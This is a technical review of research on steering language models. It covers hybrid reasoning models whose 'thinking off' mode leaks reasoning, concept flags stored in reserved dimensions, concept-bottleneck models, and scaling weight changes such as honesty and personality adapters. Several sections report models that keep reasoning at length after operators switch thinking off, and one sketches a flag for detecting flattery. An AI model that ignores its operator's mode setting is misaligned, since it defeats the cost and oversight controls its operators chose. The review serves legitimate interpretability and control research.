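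Training the Qwen model on reasoning first shortened its answers with reasoning off at every dataset size, but with fewer than 140,000 examples it also lowered their accuracy by 11 to 19 points. At 140,000 examples, accuracy was nearly the same as with mixed training (63.6% compared with 63.9%), and length fell from 776 to 586 tokens. For Llama at 20,000 examples, training on reasoning first made these answers slightly longer.

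Wang and colleagues suggest that the two goals interfere because thinking answers supply so much of the training signal that the model learns to reason but does not properly learn when to stay brief. They think training the modes in sequence separates the two tasks. The answer lengths make this explanation plausible. If the training answers were about as long as those the models later wrote on MATH500, thinking answers would make up about 93% of the text in a mixture with five thinking answers for every four short ones. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested the explanation. One test would be to give both modes equal weight in the loss and see whether the order still matters.

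### Why unpaired questions did better

Wang and colleagues found that unpaired data gave shorter answers than paired data, even though pairing keeps the model from inferring the mode from the question. They drew the questions for both modes from the same pool, so training encouraged the model to use the switch as strongly without pairs as with them. Their experiment did not test the harmful case, in which hard mathematics always comes with thinking and casual conversation never does.

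The most obvious remaining difference is that the unpaired sets covered about twice as many questions. The results can be rearranged to compare sets with roughly the same number of questions, assuming each training example is one answer.

| Questions covered (approximate) | Paired: tokens on MATH500 / AIME 2024 | Unpaired: tokens on MATH500 / AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,438 / 2,584 | 1,598 / 2,561 |
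| 40,000 | 1,086 / 2,086 | 943 / 1,913 |
| 70,000 to 80,000 | 776 / 1,293 | 885 / 1,147 |

On this comparison, the advantage of unpaired data almost disappears. The number of different questions predicts the length of the answers well, whether or not each question has a second answer. The second answer may improve accuracy, since the paired models scored 1 to 8 points higher on MATH500 with thinking off. For Llama, even with equal numbers of answers, pairing made almost no difference to length on MATH500 (at most 48 tokens at any scale).

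A developer who has plenty of questions but must pay for each answer should therefore spread the answers over different questions, after checking that both modes cover the same kinds of question. A developer with a fixed set of questions loses little or nothing by answering each one in both modes. Wang and colleagues kept such pairs of answers in their final recipe to get a larger dataset.

### What the full recipe achieves

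The recipe combines 140,000 paired examples with training in two phases. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it shortened MATH500 answers from 1,086 to 586 tokens when reasoning was switched off, with accuracy almost unchanged at 63.6%. Of the 500 tokens saved, 310 came from more data and 190 from the order of training. The number of words such as "wait" fell from 5,917 to 522, but it was 1,535 in another evaluation of the recipe on the same test, so these counts are not very stable.

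Wang and colleagues' claim that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes holds for MATH500 but not for MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. On MMLU-STEM, accuracy with thinking off fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as output length fell from 2,014 to 957 tokens. The original Qwen model they started from was more accurate (66.3%) and used fewer tokens (427).

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With reasoning switched off, the model trained with the recipe used 736 tokens on average and scored 56.5%, while the original model used 17 tokens and scored 69.0%. The trained model evidently still does some reasoning in this mode on questions unlike those in its training data.

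These experiments mostly measure control by answer length, which is only a proxy for reasoning. A short answer can contain the decisive calculation, and a long one can be a detailed explanation that shows no search for a solution. Answers could also get shorter because the model got worse, which may be what happened when training reasoning first lowered scores by up to 19 points. Lei and colleagues' judge measures reasoning more directly. Applying it to Wang and colleagues' hybrids, and to a model trained only on short answers, would show how much reasoning the recipe removed.

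### One hybrid or two separate models

Wang and colleagues also made that last comparison for length and accuracy. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had no chat training, on 80,000 examples each. One learned only from thinking answers, one only from short answers, and the hybrid from both. These are the results on MATH500.

| Training answers | Thinking on: accuracy, tokens | Thinking off: accuracy, tokens |
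|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 86.7%, 4,341 | – |
| Short only | – | 53.1%, 430 |
| Both | 86.1%, 4,539 | 77.4%, 2,971 |

The hybrid was nearly as good as the specialist with thinking on. With thinking off, it solved far more problems than the short-answer model, and its answers were seven times as long. It wrote "wait" and similar words 64,622 times, while the short-answer model never did.

Both the length and the word count lie about 60% of the way from the short-answer model to the hybrid's own thinking mode. A model that ignored the switch three times in five would produce roughly these averages, but so would one that reasoned moderately in every answer. The distribution of lengths would distinguish the two. The first model would need to learn to follow the switch, while the second would need better examples of short answers.

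The starting model also matters a lot. Wang and colleagues trained another hybrid from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, using a similar mixture of the same size. With thinking off, it used only 1,086 tokens and solved 63.2%. Their tables contradict each other on how the hybrid from the base model performs on AIME 2024 with thinking off. One gives 5% accuracy and 854 tokens, and another gives 23.3% and 5,744 tokens. The lower figures are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for the 140,000-example recipe.

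Whether the leakage is a fault depends on why someone turned thinking off. A student who wants the right answer benefits from the extra 24 points. A company that turned thinking off to control costs pays for nearly 3,000 tokens when it expected about 400. If it is willing to pay that much, it could turn thinking on and gain another 9 points for about 1,600 more tokens. Software designed to read a single letter or a category name may not be able to use the longer answer. The leakage also makes comparisons between models misleading, because a model with thinking off may score well by reasoning anyway.

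Separate models do not guarantee short answers either. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a single-mode model released as non-thinking, wrote more than 9,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024. That is about twice as many as the hybrid Qwen3-4B wrote with thinking off. Adding Qwen3's no-thinking flag to the prompt shortened the answers to 7,950 tokens but lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. The researchers propose separating the modes inside the network instead, where an existing token in the input selects a fixed path for the whole answer. Steering vectors, covered in a later section, can also change how long a model thinks without retraining.

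### Later training can move the boundary

Even when a model switches cleanly between thinking and not thinking, further training may undo that separation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning while thinking was off. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote five answers, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. Qwen3-8B's score on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words that signal second thoughts rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer.

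Much of the gain seems to come from the thinking mode that the model already had. With thinking on, the original model solved 74% of the problems. Zhu and colleagues scaled the learned weight change beyond its trained size (a later section examines this technique). Accuracy with thinking off then rose to 72% but never passed 74%. At three times the trained size, half of the answers contained a tag that closes a thinking block, although the block was already closed and nothing rewarded the tag. The original model never wrote this tag in 1,260 answers with thinking off.

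They also identified eight directions per layer along which the 8-billion-parameter model's activations differ most between the two modes. Resetting the trained model's activations along these directions to the original model's values removed 75% of the gain. This is stronger evidence than longer answers alone, because it ties the improvement to the internal difference between the modes.

This happens because training rewarded correct answers and did not penalise length or reasoning while thinking was off. Answers that resemble thinking are more often correct, so training favoured them. A developer who wants to keep the modes separate would have to reward that separation, and checking for thinking tags, as NVIDIA did, would not be enough.

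Leakage can also occur in the opposite direction. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, published in 2025, reports on Qwen3 models fine-tuned to assign diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. After this training, the models no longer used the thinking process even when it was turned on. Anyone who fine-tunes a hybrid model for one mode should therefore also test the other.

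## Concept flags written into reserved dimensions

Zhu and colleagues had to search a finished model for the directions that separate thinking from not thinking. A developer can instead decide before training where the model will store a piece of information, and then read or change it there. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, 2026) does this with Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. It reserves 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of the model's residual stream as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be on whenever the model's answer draws on its topic. Unlike the safety bit in Safe Transformer, the flags need no extra module.

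### Injecting the flags, then training the model to write them

Each topic has one to four adjacent dimensions. The flags occupy the same dimensions in each of Phi-3-Mini's 32 layers, both after the attention step and at the layer's output. Ye and Cui trained all the model's weights in two stages.

In the first stage, which lasted 5,000 steps, they overwrote the reserved dimensions with the correct values at every layer. This gave the model accurate information about the topics of the text it was predicting, and it learned to use that information by training on the ordinary loss.

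In the second stage, they stopped injecting the values and added a position loss, which trains the model to write the flags itself:

position loss = (1/32) Σₖ (1/16) Σ_d (hₖ,d − tₖ,d)²

Here hₖ,d is the model's value in layer k and reserved dimension d. The target tₖ,d is a fixed positive number if the topic is active and zero if it is not. The loss covers both points in each layer, but only the tokens of the assistant's answer. The total is

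loss = cross-entropy + λ · position loss

where λ grows during training, so that the pressure to write correct flags increases gradually.

Because the loss is a squared error, a flag can take values between off and fully on. At the start of an answer, it is uncertain which topics will come up. If a topic will be active with probability p, the average squared error is lowest when its flag is at p times the full value. For example, if 30% of funny stories involved dogs, the dog flag should start a funny story at 30% of its full value, then move towards zero or the full value as it becomes clear whether the story involves dogs.

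After training, the flags were reliable from the fifth layer on. They were less reliable in earlier layers, presumably because those layers did not yet encode the topic. The flags also activated correctly on the user's message, where the position loss did not apply.

### Why the model might have ignored the flags

The model still had 3,056 other dimensions and already represented dogs and food somewhere in them. It could have written the flags to satisfy the position loss and kept using its old representations. Changing a flag would then have had no effect on the text.

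Ye and Cui explain the opposite result by arguing that a second copy of the same information takes up room the model could use for something else, so training gradually removes it. They also state that nothing in their procedure requires the model to use the flags.

That is true only of the second stage. In the first, the injected flags gave the model information about the coming text that it could not fully infer from the words so far. If all 32 combinations of the five flags were equally common, knowing them could reduce the loss by up to 5 ln 2, or 3.47 nats, per text. The same incentive leads models to use other control variables.

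In the second stage the incentive disappears, because a flag that the model computes from the text adds no information beyond the text itself. The model still kept using the flags. This may be because they are efficient, but it may also be left over from the first stage because later training did nothing to discourage it. A run without the first stage would help to separate the two explanations, but Ye and Cui do not report one.

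### Evidence that the model uses them

Ye and Cui tested control by fixing the flags at chosen values in every layer while the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with no flags fixed, the model wrote about an inventor who wanted to translate the language of birds. With the animal and dog flags on, it wrote about a mischievous dog. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With the animal, dog and programming flags all on, it wrote about a dog that learns to code.

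The flags could also override the user's request. When the user asked for the model's favourite animal, turning the animal flag off and the food flag on made the model talk about cooking instead.

They call this control near-total, but the evidence is eight sample completions from two prompts. The samples show that the flags can change what the model writes, but there is no success rate, no measure of text quality and no comparison with simply asking for a story about a dog.

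The second test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect a topic from the model's activations. Ye and Cui gave the probes every dimension of the original model, but left out the 16 flag dimensions of the trained model. These are the results at layer 10.

| Topic | Points lost | Accuracy in the trained model, without the flags | Accuracy in the original model, all dimensions |
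|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 59.7% | 77.8% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 72.2% | 82.0% |
| Food | 9.4 | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 71.9% | 82.3% |
| Finance (no flag) | 1.6 | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The small drop for finance suggests that fine-tuning did not blur all topics equally, though finance is only one comparison topic. The losses for some flagged topics are larger than they look. If half the test texts contained each topic, guessing would score 50%, and the probes would have lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing for cats but only about a tenth for programming.

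The programming result therefore counts against the claim that control depends on erosion. Turning the programming flag on produced a story about code, even though nearly all the information about programming remained outside the flag. The model only has to read the flag to turn a topic on. Turning a topic off should be harder, because a copy of the information outside the flag could bring the topic back. The samples include cases with dogs or animals turned off, but none with programming turned off, where this risk is greatest.

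### The cost of reserving dimensions

Ye and Cui found that reserving dimensions made the model worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128.

They take this as evidence that the model would have used every reserved dimension. But going from 16 to 64 dimensions raised perplexity by 0.88, while the next 64 raised it by only 0.18. A shortage of dimensions alone would not produce this pattern, so something else about the training runs probably contributed. It is also unclear whether the model with no flags had been fine-tuned on the same synthetic texts. Perplexity may miss losses in particular skills, and Ye and Cui did not test arithmetic, which had suffered most in Safe Transformer.

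### From topics to behaviour

The training data were labelled texts with and without a concept, not contrastive pairs. Ye and Cui had language models generate 50,000 subjects, assigned each a random subset of the five flags, and asked for one text per subject that required knowledge of the flagged topics. A text could have the dog flag without containing the word "dog". The texts totalled about 100 million tokens.

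This is close to the unpaired design with coin-flip labels, but the user's message was part of the generated text and could reveal the flag, for instance by asking about the world's most popular pet. Turning the dog flag off also only means that the answer is about something else, so the two settings are not opposites.

A developer who wanted a flag for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could train the model on requests for feedback on poems. Each poem would need a candid and a flattering answer, with the flag on for the flattering one. The data should also include good poems that get praise in both answers. Otherwise the model could learn to associate the flag with praise in general.

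Pairing makes the flag a better control, and the first stage would work as before. But the second stage trains the model to predict the flag from the text, and in paired data the prompt does not indicate the flag's value. At the start of every answer, the squared error would therefore be lowest with the flag at half its full value. If nobody set the flag, the model would begin in a state that never occurred in the first stage, and its default behaviour could be a mixture of the two modes.

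The developer could solve this by training the flag to be off by default and training on the flattering answers only with the flag injected. The developer could also separate the two jobs, as Castillo and colleagues do. In their model, one output predicts the labels for the next stretch of text, and the model relies on those predictions when nobody sets the labels. Training the model to write the flag would still be useful later in an answer, once the mode is clear from the words, because an operator could then see the flag rise when the model starts to flatter.

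### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Ye and Cui needed labels for all their texts. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fixed a concept's location with labels for fewer than one example in a thousand, though in a far simpler network. They trained autoencoders, which compute an internal vector from a colour and reconstruct the colour from it. The vector had four or five dimensions, and the hidden layers had at most 16 units.

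They scaled every internal vector z to length 1 and chose a direction v for red in advance. Three terms in the loss organised the space:

- An anchor term, 1 − z·v, pulled examples labelled red towards v.
- A separation term penalised pairs of examples whose vectors were nearly the same, so that colours spread out.
- A repulsion term, used in one of the two designs, pushed all examples away from the red dimension. The anchor term then pulled the labelled ones back.

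About 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label "red". To suppress red, Fraser and Wielopolski removed the component of z along v. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from zero to 0.28, while the errors for lime, cyan and purple did not change. Replacing red with medium grey would give an error of 0.25, so the network had essentially lost the ability to reconstruct red.

They also tried to delete red permanently by setting the weights for its dimension to zero. Without the repulsion term, this also destroyed cyan, which is the opposite of red and evidently depended on the other end of the same dimension. With repulsion, deletion removed red and left cyan intact. For each design, these results come from the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs. Deletion was much less consistent across runs than suppression.

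The cyan result matters for contrastive pairs because their two behaviours are opposites by design. If a model stored flattery at one end of a dimension and candour at the other, deleting that dimension could remove both. Ye and Cui's position loss reduces this risk because its target for an inactive flag is zero rather than a negative number.

Fraser and Wielopolski leave language models to future work. They expect that language may need more labels, and that a transformer might carry a concept past the anchored layer through its residual connections. Their colour networks had at least as much room as a colour needs, so experiments on them cannot test Ye and Cui's claim that a shortage of room removes duplicates.

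### Concept-bottleneck language models

A concept bottleneck gives each labelled concept its own unit and makes the prediction pass through those units. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied this to text generation. A final linear layer connects each concept unit to the words associated with it, so setting the "sport" unit high should produce text about sport. The units' accuracy at detecting concepts in prompts was less than one percentage point below that of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned for the task.

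Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a much larger version at the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It fills in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Before the last layer, it replaces the hidden state with a sum of three parts:

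hidden state = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a learned vector Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1. The second covers about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Since the last layer is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each predicted word. Most of the labels are topics, as in Ye and Cui's work. About 80 describe tone, and only eight concern alignment.

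The training schedule resembles Ye and Cui's. At first, the correct labels always replaced the model's own estimates of the known concepts, but the share replaced fell to half during pretraining and to zero in a later stage. Madsen and colleagues added a loss that penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, rather than relying on efficiency to remove duplicates. Even so, the overlap between the parts rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which they attribute to heavier masking and less help from the correct labels. This suggests that a model does not always end up with a single copy of a concept by itself.

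Knowing a concept's location did not guarantee good steering either. Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Version of Steerling-8B and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
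| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before further training, about a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions to its hidden states. They therefore added four short training phases in which they injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing related words. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving quality. Ye and Cui had avoided this problem by injecting flags from the start, in the same way they later set them.

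Even after this training, steering scored slightly lower than plain prompting had with the earlier version. Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the later version, so the remaining gap could be larger.

An outside test found no useful control. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to recognise medical emergencies in messages from patients. It caught 47 of the 132 emergencies that a physician had written for the test and missed the other 85. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of emergency. The best setting turned those concepts off, the opposite of what one would expect, and corrected 17 misses but lost 25 correct detections. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections.

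These numbers look much like noise. A model that raised the alarm at random for 36% of these messages, Steerling's original rate, would correct about 30 misses and lose about 30 detections. Basu and colleagues also generated the original answers with random sampling, so some answers might have changed without any steering. They altered the concept strengths in the bottleneck, whereas Madsen and colleagues' steering phases trained the model to respond to vectors added in earlier layers. The test therefore doesn't rule out that method, but it shows that a labelled concept can have a fixed place in the network without giving an operator control over the decision it seems to describe.

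## Scaling a weight change up and down

Most of the control variables so far have two or three settings. Fine-tuning also offers a continuous one. If W stands for the original weights and Δ for everything that fine-tuning added to them, an operator can run the model with

W(α) = W + αΔ

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value of 0.5 adds half the weight change Δ, and −1 subtracts all of it from the original weights. With a LoRA adapter, Δ is the product BA.

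This is called task arithmetic, and Ilharco and colleagues introduced it in 2022. They found that adding the changes from several tasks can improve a model on all of them. Subtracting a change makes the model forget the task, according to the summary of this result in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023). For example, a developer can fine-tune a model on toxic text, then subtract the resulting change from the original model to try to make it less toxic.

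### What subtraction cancels

In the earlier example of answers to poems, suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on the candid answers and another on the flattering ones. Both copies learn the format of the answers and something about poetry, but they move in opposite directions on candour. In real weight changes these parts are mixed together, but subtraction works in the same way.

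| Weight change | Format | Poetry | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| From candid answers, Δ₊ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| From flattering answers, Δ₋ | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Flattering change reversed, −Δ₋ | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Half the difference, ½(Δ₊ − Δ₋) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Reversing the flattering weight change makes answers more candid, but it also damages the model's formatting and knowledge of poetry. Subtracting the flattering change from the candid one avoids this because the parts they share cancel. The difference still includes anything else that varies with candour. If the flattering answers were also shorter, scaling the difference would change the length of the model's answers too.

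Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) show in *Personality Vector* what happens without the second change. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues showing a high or low level of each of five personality traits, which gave ten weight changes. They then subtracted one change at a time from the original model and scored the resulting model's answers to a personality interview from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Original model | High-trait change subtracted | Low-trait change subtracted |
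|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait weight change should raise the trait score. Sun and colleagues write that it did, but in their figures all five scores fell below the original model's. The edited models also gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", so subtraction had evidently removed some of their ability to hold a personal conversation. Every pair of the ten weight changes had a cosine similarity above 0.3. If their trait-specific parts were unrelated, the part they share would make up at least 30% of each change's squared length.

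The same problem arises with toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) removes the components that the toxic weight change shares with other weight changes, then subtracts what remains. It reports that accuracy on unrelated tasks declined more slowly when more weight changes were available for identifying the shared components, but that two were not enough to prevent the worst losses.

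### Concept Sliders

Image generators had adapters trained for use in both directions before language models did. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and repeatedly predict the noise to remove. To make a slider for age, they trained a LoRA adapter so that its noise prediction for "person" matched

ε(person) + η·[ε(old person) − ε(young person)]

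where ε is the original model's prediction and η sets the strength. The user then varies α to make the person older or younger.

With this loss alone, changing someone's age often changed their gender or race as well. Gandikota and colleagues therefore summed the bracketed difference over several versions of the two prompts, with each version naming the same race in both. The share of images with an unwanted change fell from 0.36 to 0.10. As with pairing, whatever appears in both prompts cannot define the direction. The adapter's low rank also helped. Without that restriction, the share was 0.19.

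Some attributes are hard to put into words, so they also trained sliders on pairs of images, such as the same face with smaller eyes (A) and larger eyes (B):

loss = ‖ε₋(A) − noise‖² + ‖ε₊(B) − noise‖²

Here ε₋ is the prediction with the adapter's sign reversed and ε₊ is the prediction with its normal sign. Both directions are trained, so the negative setting no longer depends on extrapolation. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) uses the same symmetry with very little data to train an adapter that turns the lights in a scene on or off depending on its sign.

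### How far the scale stays smooth

The edited weights are a linear function of α, but the model's behaviour may not be linear in α. If two successive layers each multiply their input by 1, and an adapter adds 0.5α to each multiplier, the output is (1 + 0.5α)² times the input. This factor is 0.25 at α = −1, 1 at α = 0 and 2.25 at α = 1, so raising α from 0 to 1 changes it by 1.25, while lowering α from 0 to −1 changes it by only 0.75. A transformer has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, so researchers have to measure whether α works as a smooth scale.

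*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found no loss in perplexity between a model trained on positive film reviews and one trained on negative reviews. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, tested five attributes on Llama2-7b. For each they trained two LoRA adapters on opposite extremes, such as polite and impolite text, and combined them as

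W + αΔ₊ + (1 − α)Δ₋

In this formula, α = 0 gives one extreme and α = 1 gives the other. The formula equals W + M + (2α − 1)D, where M is the average of the two changes and D is half their difference. Changing α therefore scales only the difference between the adapters and keeps what they share at full strength, which is preferable when the shared part is a useful skill.

Classifier scores for all five attributes rose smoothly between the extremes, roughly linearly for politeness, formality and simplicity, while sentiment and humour levelled off near one or both ends. Scaling still worked from about α = −1 to about α = 2, which is three times as far from the midpoint as the trained extremes. Beyond that range, the scores became erratic and perplexity rose sharply. The simplicity adapters were trained on children's stories and chapters from novels, so scaling them probably also changes the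 genre.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separated the strength of an attribute from the quality of the text. For each prompt they took an answer with the attribute and an opposite answer, whose probabilities are p₊ and p₋, and calculated

preference = ln(p₊ / p₋)

utility = ln[(p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋)]

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, so preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If stronger control changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −4.60 because the model has become less likely to give either answer.

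Xu and colleagues applied LoRA adapters, direct weight changes and steering vectors at a single layer in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three produced similar curves. Preference rose in a straight line for small multipliers and then flattened, while utility was highest near a multiplier of zero and declined in both directions. Their explanation is that large changes push activations outside the region that the later layers learned to process. Utility is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since it also falls when the model prefers a third answer that is just as good.

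For a single personality trait, Sun and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the multiplier α and the interview score for α up to 2, with little change in how well the model followed instructions. A correlation this high does not mean the relationship is linear, and the score cannot exceed 5. The high-openness model already scored 5.0 at α = 1, so larger multipliers could not raise its score.

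A multiplier of α = 1 applies a weight change at whatever size training happened to produce, so a multiplier that is safe for one adapter may be too large for another. In experiments on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering* (2026) rescaled weight changes without altering their direction. Shrinking a change made accuracy much less sensitive to the multiplier, and enlarging it had the opposite effect.

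Choosing the multiplier carefully may gain little over using a fixed one. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes a rule that uses a calibration set to choose a multiplier of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The rule takes the largest value that keeps the estimated risk of regressions within 10%. For 24 trained adapters, it chose 1 in 17 cases, 0.75 in six and 0.5 in one. The average result was 8.0 points better than before training, but only 0.38 points better than using 0.75 every time, a difference that could be due to chance. Instead of relying on one multiplier, *Fusian* (2026) saves adapters from different stages of training on a personality trait, keeps ten stable ones, and trains a small network to choose how to mix them for a requested intensity.

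### Adding two changes

If two adapters affect different parts of the model's behaviour, adding them together should give two independent controls. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this property weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial condition for task arithmetic in vision-language models. Disentanglement is not guaranteed, because the second adapter operates on activations that the first has already changed.

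Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis combined all five attributes and found that changing one usually had little effect on the others, although humour and formality were an exception in some combinations. Their mixing weights always add to 1, so when all five attributes are weighted equally, each change is applied at only a fifth of its strength. This protects the quality of the text but limits how strongly the model can express any one attribute.

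Sun and colleagues did not impose that limit, and instruction following got worse once the five multipliers added up to more than 2, so they used only values from 0.1 to 0.4 for combinations. The average correlation between multiplier and interview score was then 0.58, compared with over 0.9 for single traits. Part of that drop occurs because a narrower range of multipliers lowers the correlation even if control is just as good. Randomly removing half the entries of each change and doubling the rest, which reduces the overlap between changes, raised the correlation to 0.65. Describing the personality in the prompt instead achieved 0.83.

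### AntiPaSTO

The language-model methods above mostly learn from finished text. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) instead trained an adapter for honesty on 800 pairs of unfinished prompts. The prompts in a pair differ in one word. One describes the model as honest and the other as dishonest, and both continue with the same question or sentence. Training uses the model's internal activations at the end of each prompt, before the model writes an answer, so nobody has to write or label answers.

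The adapter changes weight matrices that write to the residual stream. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into input directions V, strengths S and output directions U:

W(α) = U·(S + αΔS)·R(α)·Vᵀ + remainder

Training learns the change in strengths, ΔS, and a rotation R of the input directions. Reversing the sign of α reverses the rotation exactly. The formula is defined only for α = −1, 0 and 1, so it does not provide a continuous scale.

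Let d be the difference between the activations for the honest and dishonest prompts in the original model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the amounts by which the adapter changes that difference at α = 1 and α = −1. The main part of the loss is based on

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d) · c

where c, between 0 and 1, is higher when the changes stay within a few selected dimensions. If δ₊ has a cosine of 0.8 with d and δ₋ has −0.8, the product of the cosines is −0.64. If both point the same way, it is +0.64. Minimising a therefore pushes the two settings in opposite directions along the honesty axis.

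Two penalties keep the text usable. The first applies when the share of probability that moves between tokens exceeds 0.3·√(H + 0.1), where H is the original model's entropy at that point. This threshold is 9.5% when the next token is certain and 31% when the entropy is 1 nat. The second applies unless the two settings shift the model's preferences in opposite directions. Training doesn't determine which sign corresponds to honesty, so Clark checks afterwards on a small validation set.

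He tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers, such as whether to tell a white lie to keep a job. He also included 40 control questions, on topics like arithmetic and favourite colours, whose answers should not depend on honesty. His score, Steering F1, rises with intended changes and falls with changes in the wrong direction or on control questions. These are the results for Gemma-3-1B.

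| Method | Steering F1 | Intended changes | Wrong direction | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompt | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Prompt written by GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| Activation addition (steering vector) | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO had the strongest effect on honesty, and few of its changes went the wrong way. But it also changed nearly half of the control answers, a larger share than for the questions it was supposed to affect. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, going from α = −1 to α = 1 moved honesty answers by 0.8 nats and answers about arbitrary preferences by 1.6. The adapter clearly affects honesty answers, but these figures don't support treating it as a way to adjust honesty alone.

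In one example from that model, the scores for telling a white lie are 1.125 at α = −1, 0.625 at α = 0 and 1.000 at α = 1. The score is higher at both α = −1 and α = 1 than at α = 0, so the change is not monotonic, although Clark presents the example as a clean demonstration of smooth, monotonic change. The model recommends the lie at all three values of α.

AntiPaSTO beat simple prompting on five models of up to four billion parameters, but with the default settings it usually failed on larger ones. After a search over settings, the best run on Gemma-3-12B scored 43.9, compared with 17.2 for prompting, but changed 68% of the control answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best run scored 9.4, compared with 19.9 for prompting. Results also varied considerably with the random seed. Activation addition did better on Qwen3-4B than on Gemma, scoring 6.1 on Qwen3-4B compared with 9.3 for AntiPaSTO, so Clark's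 claim that activation addition fails entirely is too strong.

In his component tests, replacing the rotation-based adapter with LoRA lowered the score from 21.4 to 1.0. He suspects a fundamental problem with learning such a switch in ordinary weight space. But Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis got smooth control from LoRA by training on finished text at both extremes, so the problem may lie in combining LoRA with a loss on internal activations.

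### Separate adapters or one set of weights

Storage is rarely the deciding factor. A rank-8 adapter on four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has 8.4 million parameters, which take up about 17 megabytes at 16 bits each. A second copy of an eight-billion-parameter model would take up 16 gigabytes at the same precision.

Setting a separate adapter's multiplier to zero recovers the original model exactly, as *LARA* (2026) notes of the small add-on modules it trains and scales in the same way. No setting of a magic token does this, because training the modes has changed the weights they share. A separate adapter also lets a company keep an unfiltered mode off its public server.

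Keeping all modes in one set of weights makes it easier to serve many users, because requests with different labels can run together on the same model. Different multipliers require either separate merged copies or extra computation to apply the adapter to each request. Each labelled mode also has its own training examples, whereas developers usually don't train the model at multipliers such as −1 or 0.5, although Gandikota and colleagues trained both signs.

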